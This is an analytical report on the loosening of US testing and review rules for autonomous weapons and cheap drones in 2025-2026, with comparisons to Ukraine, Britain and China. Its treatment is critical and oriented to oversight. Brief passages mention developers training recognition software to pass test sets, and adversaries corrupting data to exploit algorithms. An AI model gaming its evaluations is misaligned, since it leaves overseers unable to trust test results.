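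A provision of Congress's defence act for fiscal 2026, *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of waiving the senior review. The notice must explain the reason, describe the weapon or technology, and state how long the waiver should last. The law also covers waivers under any directive that replaces the current one.

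Congress receives the notice after the decision, so it could learn of a three-week deployment after the deployment had ended. The law also applies only to waivers. A drone with terminal guidance is exempt from senior review and so needs no waiver, and a new directive with more exemptions would lead to fewer notices. If the Barrier Removal Board relaxed some other testing policy, that might not count as a waiver under the directive.

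The Senate Armed Services Committee went much further in its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill, finished on 10 June 2026. According to Liang, the draft would write the existing review process into law and set criteria for testing autonomous weapons. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would have to ensure that the weapons work in realistic conditions against an adapting enemy, while the Pentagon proposes to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

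If the review were written into law, the Barrier Removal Board could not waive it, because the board can waive only "non-statutory" requirements. A later defence secretary also could not remove it by rewriting the directive.

The Senate draft would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Most combat counts omit harm, and the record would help fill that gap. It would still leave out errors that nobody saw, so it would not be enough on its own to calculate a rate of unintended harm.

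Other requirements in the draft could be difficult for cheap drones to meet:

- Operators must be able to supervise the weapon and intervene or end an attack.
- The weapon must have a fail-safe that allows manual control.
- The weapon must keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets.

A drone with no radio, like the V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in late 2025, would fail the first two requirements unless lawmakers or officials allowed a substitute, such as a timer that ends the mission. Even a drone with a radio would struggle to meet them under heavy jamming. Records are easier to create than to recover, because the warhead usually destroys the drone's memory. The drone could send a short record before impact, but a jammer could block that too.

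The committee urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI, and its Republican majority accepted language drawn largely from a Democratic bill. The House version of the defence bill is less specific, telling the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues but leaving it more of the decisions.

Neither version appears to have become law. The House approved its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version the week before. The main dispute was over the war in Iran, and the House had also tied its bill to a contested measure on voter identification. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still referred to the Senate's own version, and the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* lists no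 agreed text. Negotiators could therefore still drop the testing provisions, although these did not cause the deadlock.

### Counting delay as a risk

The Pentagon's most recent orders affect weapons that shoot drones down. A memo of 28 September 2026 requires officials who review counter-drone requests to treat delays as operational risks (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Under a corrected version dated 5 November, officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone body (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

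These orders matter for autonomous weapons because some counter-drone systems choose their own targets. Supervised systems that protect bases are exempt from the senior review, so the main checks on them are the ordinary testing, safety and legal reviews. The memo calls for speeding up these reviews.

The corrected memo keeps the legal reviews, but military organisations now send completed reviews to the department's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser. The earlier version gave this role to a deputy general counsel for a group of drone programmes, who was also to help coordinate a "fielding review". Hegseth removed the sentence about the fielding review as well. A footnote describes the correction as removing references to the deputy general counsel, and the Pentagon did not immediately tell Vincent what had prompted it. The change may be purely administrative, and it does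 not show that counter-drone weapons can now skip a fielding review.

Hegseth cited a series of unauthorised drone flights over American bases and other sensitive sites as the reason. The memo reads, "Protection against the threat of drones will not be delayed by self-imposed restrictions," which echoes the July 2025 promise about lethality. Lieutenant Colonel Adam Scher, a spokesman for the task force, said the aim was to remove barriers to "lawful, safe, and effective" operations.

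Recording the harm caused by delay is sensible, because a base without defences can lose aircraft or people while reviewers wait for another test. But reviewers also need to know the risks of fielding a weapon too early. An interceptor that misses over an American town may fall on a house, and one that misidentifies its target could hit a civilian aircraft. If officials must report every denial to the task force but no one records approvals that lead to accidents, officials will have a personal reason to approve doubtful systems.

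Some of the memo's other measures could save time without that problem. The task force is to keep a shared store of technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures, so that each service need not repeat the same analysis. The department also wants to cut cybersecurity approvals from months to days or weeks, but only for "tested, validated systems".

If the new Autonomous Warfare Command buys its own cheap drones, the department will have to decide whether the command also tests them. Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities" over buying them. Directive 3000.09 assigns testing and legal review to the military services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies, while other combatant commands are responsible for using weapons as the testers and reviewers intended. According to Vincent, a memo of 30 November calls for talks with Congress about the command's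 powers by the end of the year. Under the memo, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation.

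## Whether expendability is what lowers the bar

The Pentagon has loosened several checks on weapons while buying cheap drones in growing numbers, but the drones' low price may not be the reason. If it is, we would expect checks on cheap weapons to have loosened before checks on expensive ones, and officials to have cited price when they made the changes. We would also expect checks against unintended harm to have loosened along with checks against losing the drone, because someone who considers every failure minor has no reason to treat the two differently.

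Explanations other than expendability predict different patterns. If wartime urgency is the cause, checks would loosen for anything troops need at the front, whatever it costs, and tighten again after the war. If competition with China is the cause, officials would cite Chinese production, and forces in the Pacific would benefit first. A general preference for speed would affect fighter aircraft as well as quadcopters. Budget cuts would leave the rules in place but reduce the number of people who apply them. If software is changing faster than reviewers can assess it, officials would mainly relax the retesting of updates.

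Several of these explanations could be true at once. Officials who want speed for other reasons may start with cheap drones because mistakes with them seem tolerable.

### Sorting the American changes

| Change | Covers only cheap weapons? | Is price a stated reason? | Failures concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts to the operational testing office, May 2025 | No | No; redundant work and delay | All kinds |
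| Small-drone memo, July 2025 | Mostly, though the limit is weight | Yes, with foreign production and red tape | Losses and unintended harm |
| AI strategy, January 2026 | No | No; a race with rivals | All kinds |
| Order to update Directive 3000.09, June 2026 | No | No; bureaucracy and rivals | Mainly unintended harm |
| Counter-drone memos, September and November 2026 | No | No; drone flights over bases | Misses and unintended harm |

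Checks on expensive weapons loosened before checks on cheap ones. Hegseth halved the staff of the testing office, which works mainly on expensive programmes, six weeks before he signed the drone memo. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, puts the cut at nearly 74 per cent, apparently because it counts contractors as well.

The military also accepts unfinished weapons when they are very expensive. The Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, reports that the armed services agreed to take new F-35 fighters with some combat functions disabled because the software for their new computers was unstable. By the end of September 2025, they had received 158 of these aircraft, none ready for combat. *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), by Congress's auditors at GAO, reports at least $49 billion in planned spending on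 23 of the costliest programmes in a fast-track scheme. Accepting unfinished weapons looks much more like a general preference for speed than an effect of low prices.

Price is a stated reason only in the small-drone memo, which called for cheap, consumable drones. Even there, Hegseth put more weight on the millions of drones adversaries were building. Lieber Institute's *Unleashing Drone Dominance* (2025) notes that the memo gave Indo-Pacific units priority for new drones, as we would expect if China were the reason.

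The prediction about unintended harm is partly right. The same memo dropped most airworthiness certification and material release, checks that protect people as well as drones. However, it kept the weapons boards and did not change Directive 3000.09. The other four changes may also weaken protection against harm, but officials did not justify them by the drones' price.

The drone memo matters more than a count of documents suggests. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that Hegseth expects hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year and millions in later years. Cheap drones therefore probably account for most of the loosening when counted by weapon. The five changes are also not independent evidence, because Hegseth issued four of them. And officials may find it easier to cite China in public than to admit that they worry less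 about cheap weapons.

The Pentagon proposes to cut the testing office's funding by two-thirds while seeking about $50 billion in one-off funding, on top of its normal budget, to expand autonomous and robotic systems. It is therefore choosing to spend less on testing, and a shortage of money explains very little of that decision.

Low prices may still affect how much testing a weapon gets. DOT&E judged that the Navy had too little data for a production decision on the MQ-25, a large refuelling drone, because the Navy had not done adequate early trials with representative aircraft. The Navy had planned that decision for the summer of 2025 and later moved it to the following fiscal year. Nobody outside the service would normally have the same chance to object to a batch of 2,500 quadcopters. Cheap drones therefore already had less outside scrutiny, but this was true long before 2025, so it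 can't explain why the rules changed then.

### Uncrewed wingmen

If expendability weakens testing, the effect might spread to expensive aircraft. The best case to examine is the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly with crewed fighters. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Revisiting Production Goals for CCA with Eye Toward ‘Scale’* gives price estimates of $5 million to $30 million each, enough to buy 5,000 to 30,000 FPV drones.

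The Air Force was considering lighter checks for attritable jets years before FPV drones became common. Host (2019), in *AFA 2019*, reported that its research laboratory wanted to certify fewer items on aircraft such as the XQ-58A Valkyrie because nobody is aboard, the aircraft need not last for decades, and each item costs money to certify. Officials also hoped that fewer requirements would speed up development and attract small companies. This is a better example of expendability lowering the bar than any of the changes since 2025. The reasons justify fewer checks on equipment that protects a pilot or prevents wear over thirty years, but they do not address the risk that the jet falls on a town.

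By 2023 the Air Force was trying to drop the label "attritable." In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Combat Command Planner*, Major General Scott Jobe calls it a "common misconception" that the new wingmen are attritable. Commanders might send one on a one-way mission, but the Air Force would design them to last for years, perhaps five, ten or fifteen. Shephard Media's *USAF plans major CCA expansion with new suppliers and billions in funding* still called the planned aircraft "attritable" in June 2026.

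The lighter approach to certification continued after official use of the word ended. The U.S. Air Force briefing *Collaborative Combat Aircraft* lists "tailored airworthiness" and "risk tolerant flight test" among its methods. It also states that "schedule is sacred" and that readers should expect concurrency, which means building aircraft before testing is complete. But the briefing presents tailored certification as a way to gain speed, not to save money, and does not specify which items the Air Force dropped.

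The Air Force has treated the wingmen much more like expensive aircraft than like FPV drones. Early in 2026 it flew them with inert weapons to check that they could carry the load safely, according to ASDNews' *CCA Program Progresses Through Deliberate Weapons Integration Testing* (2026). Nobody was hurt when a YFQ-42A crashed in April, but flights still stopped for six weeks. The autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, and General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) reports that technical authorities approved a software correction before flights resumed. A software fault shared by thousands of quadcopters would justify a similar pause.

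Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the programme, defended the crash as the result of accepting risk in testing instead of in combat, according to Breaking Defense. Losing an unarmed jet over the desert to find an error early is a good use of expendability, because it reduces the chance of harm later. But the benefit shrinks if production runs ahead of the tests. The Air Force ordered production in June, four months early, and plans to buy more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. Trevithick (2026), in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*, described the aircraft's first large exercise in September as still to come. Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*, reported the first missile shot from an internal weapons bay only in December, at a digital target. An update can correct faulty software in aircraft already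 built, but fixing a faulty weapons bay would take much more work.

The Air Force has also divided the software in a way that could weaken checks on harm. Autonomy Global's *An Inside Look at the Air Force’s Robot Wingmen* explains that "flight autonomy" keeps the aircraft in the air and counts as safety-critical. "Mission autonomy" carries out tactics, and developers can update or replace it quickly without touching the flight controls. Separating the two is good engineering, since a change in tactics should not be able to cause a crash. But an error in mission autonomy seems more likely than one in flight autonomy to send a missile at the wrong aircraft. If "safety-critical" refers only to staying in the air, the strictest checks will not cover the software that can misdirect the jet's weapons, even though that software changes most often.

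Operators will influence what the Air Force pays for mission autonomy. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* describes contracts under which a supplier earns the whole licence fee only if its software gives operators a useful combat capability. That should discourage companies from selling software that doesn't work, but it can discourage false attacks only if operators look for them.

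It is unclear whether the wingmen need senior review. In 2023 Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, said the review did not apply to early research, and Breaking Defense (2023) counted the wingmen among programmes at that stage. They have now entered formal development, the stage at which an autonomous weapon would need its first review. The Air Force calls them semi-autonomous, which would exempt them if a person always selects the targets. Its contract announcement does not mention a review.

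### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could increase the influence of price more than any rule change has so far. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command's approved mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying more value than it spends on buying and operating its drones. In the same article, Hegseth argues for the command mainly on other grounds, calling for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt" and promising to combine buying weapons with using them.

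Putting buyers and users together has advantages, because troops who depend on a drone will quickly reject one that keeps crashing, and a single large buyer can afford long trials. But buyers and users will mostly notice losses and misses, and a cost-exchange calculation that includes only equipment leaves out unintended harm.

The command could include it by giving each harmful event a cost, H. With a launch cost C, a hit rate p and a harm rate h, the cost per hit becomes

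(C + hH) / p.

Suppose two versions of a drone each cost $3,000 to launch, and the command sets H at $1 million.

| | Careless version | Careful version |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 30% | 20% |
| Unintended-harm rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Cost per hit, ignoring harm | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| Cost per hit, including harm | about $43,000 | $20,000 |

If the command ignored harm, it would buy the careless version. The figure for H would be arbitrary, and meeting it would not make an unlawful attack lawful. The command would still need trials large enough to estimate h, which a contest judged on price and hits does not require.

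Much will depend on whether the people who test the command's drones report to the same commander who has to win the cost exchange.

### Ukraine, Britain and China

Ukraine is the strongest evidence that expendability lowers the bar. Steckler reports that testing and approving an uncrewed system used to take one to two years and now sometimes takes as little as two weeks. Steckler attributes the change to the fight for national survival and to drones so cheap and plentiful that the army can abandon those that fail. One soldier said of faulty systems, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it."

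The timing suggests that the invasion mattered more than the price. Cheap commercial quadcopters were on sale for years before 2022, and approval still took a year or more during that time. Once the war required a faster process, the low price probably made it tolerable. The soldier's method also works only for failures that soldiers can see, so it misses much unintended harm.

Ukraine has been slower to let drones choose their own targets. Steckler argues that Ukraine demands more reliability from fully autonomous systems because more is at stake when they fail, and notes that it trained over 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. If cheap airframes alone lowered the reliability required, Ukraine would have had less reason to keep training so many people, although pilots are also still better than the software at many tasks. Ukraine's tests of target-selecting drones in Crimea may be a sign that it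 is becoming less cautious.

Britain's published rules depend more on risk and human control than on price. As a party to Additional Protocol I, Britain must legally review every new weapon, including cheap ones. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on military AI rejects weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", and its 2024 directive on dependable AI applies across the armed forces. The ministry's aviation regulator sets lighter airworthiness rules for low-risk uncrewed aircraft, taking account of their weight and where they fly. A small British drone could therefore face fewer aviation checks than a large one but the same legal question about its targets. None of these rules sets a required number of trials or an acceptable rate of mistaken attacks, so it is hard to tell how strict they are in practice.

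Much less is known about China, which does not publish the trial results or error rates that would show whether cheap drones face lighter testing. It is also a party to the protocol, so it has the same duty of legal review. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, China described unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout a mission, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to evolve on their own. If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, a cheap drone with a working stop command would not meet the definition. According to Steckler, China is reportedly training soldiers to corrupt enemy data and exploit weaknesses in algorithms, so American tests need to include deliberate deception even if Chinese tests do not.

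### Testing faster without testing less

Soldiers can die while they wait for a weapon, which is a strong argument for fielding it quickly, whatever its price. Suppose a new drone would save two soldiers a week, and an eight-week trial has a one-in-four chance of finding a fault that would otherwise kill 40 people. Waiting for the trial to finish would lose 16 lives and save ten on average, so the army should not hold the drone back for the whole trial. In peacetime, no one would die because of the delay, so the trial is clearly worthwhile. The drone's price does not change either result, except that a trial is easier to afford when the drone is cheap.

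This argument justifies more risk in Ukraine than in a country at peace. It also assumes that less testing means earlier delivery, which is often wrong. Steckler gives the example of THAAD, an American missile defence system whose contract dates from 1992. Its manufacturer blamed years of failed tests on rushed development and poor quality control, and the first system entered service only in 2008. GAO found that 18 of 40 programmes that joined the fast-track scheme between 2018 and 2025 had started with immature technology, which delayed useful weapons. The Switchblade reached the field fairly quickly, but Steckler writes that its limited early tests left it unprepared for the jamming in Ukraine.

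Steckler concludes that testing should be "modernized, not eliminated", in the words of the paper's summary. Under Steckler's proposals, the Pentagon would hire people to attack its own autonomous systems, for instance by fooling their sensors, and would expand its simulators and drone ranges. Troops could report faulty equipment anonymously. Steckler thinks testing by users in the field may be enough for cheaper systems with narrow functions. That is sensible for a drone that a pilot steers to its target, but a cheap drone can also choose targets, which is not a narrow function. The paper would be clearer if it based the amount of testing on what the software can do, regardless of price.

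Wood and Hamilton want weapons review to run alongside development. They argue that if review begins when a weapon is ready for service, it falls behind the technology, and any defect it finds may force engineers to redo every later version built on the same mistake. They would place advisers inside companies. These advisers could catch problems sooner, especially at small drone makers that have no lawyers or testers of their own. But advisers who spend months helping to build a drone may become reluctant to criticise it, so someone independent would still have to judge the finished weapon.

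They also warn against removing rules without asking why they exist, since many are responses to past accidents. They cite Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), which traces military accidents to flaws in how armed forces buy systems and develop software. If Ding is right, these flaws arise well before a weapon reaches a test range, and a low price does not remove them. A cheap drone built without advice from its users can have the same kind of flaw as an expensive aircraft.

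Michael Meier, writing for the Lieber Institute, would move legal reviews from the Pentagon to military lawyers nearer the front, while keeping senior reviewers involved for consistency. Meier worries that when local units buy their own drones, some weapons may get no review at all. A local lawyer could quickly assess a new grenade mount, but recognition software is much harder to review locally because the lawyer needs error rates that the unit probably can't measure. Different units might also reach different conclusions about the same program.

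Shared tests could supply some of that evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes that the Pentagon regularly compare AI models on the same tasks and measures. For target recognition, the Pentagon could keep a large collection of pictures in which most vehicles are civilian, and test every software update on them overnight. The pictures would have to stay secret, or developers could train their software to pass. Even some supporters of faster adoption want this kind of capacity. An article in War on the Rocks calls the removal of bureaucratic barriers long overdue but insufficient, and raises the question of whether the department can evaluate its AI before deploying it. The Barrier Removal Board can waive testing requirements quickly, but building a test collection good enough to replace some of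 them would take much longer.
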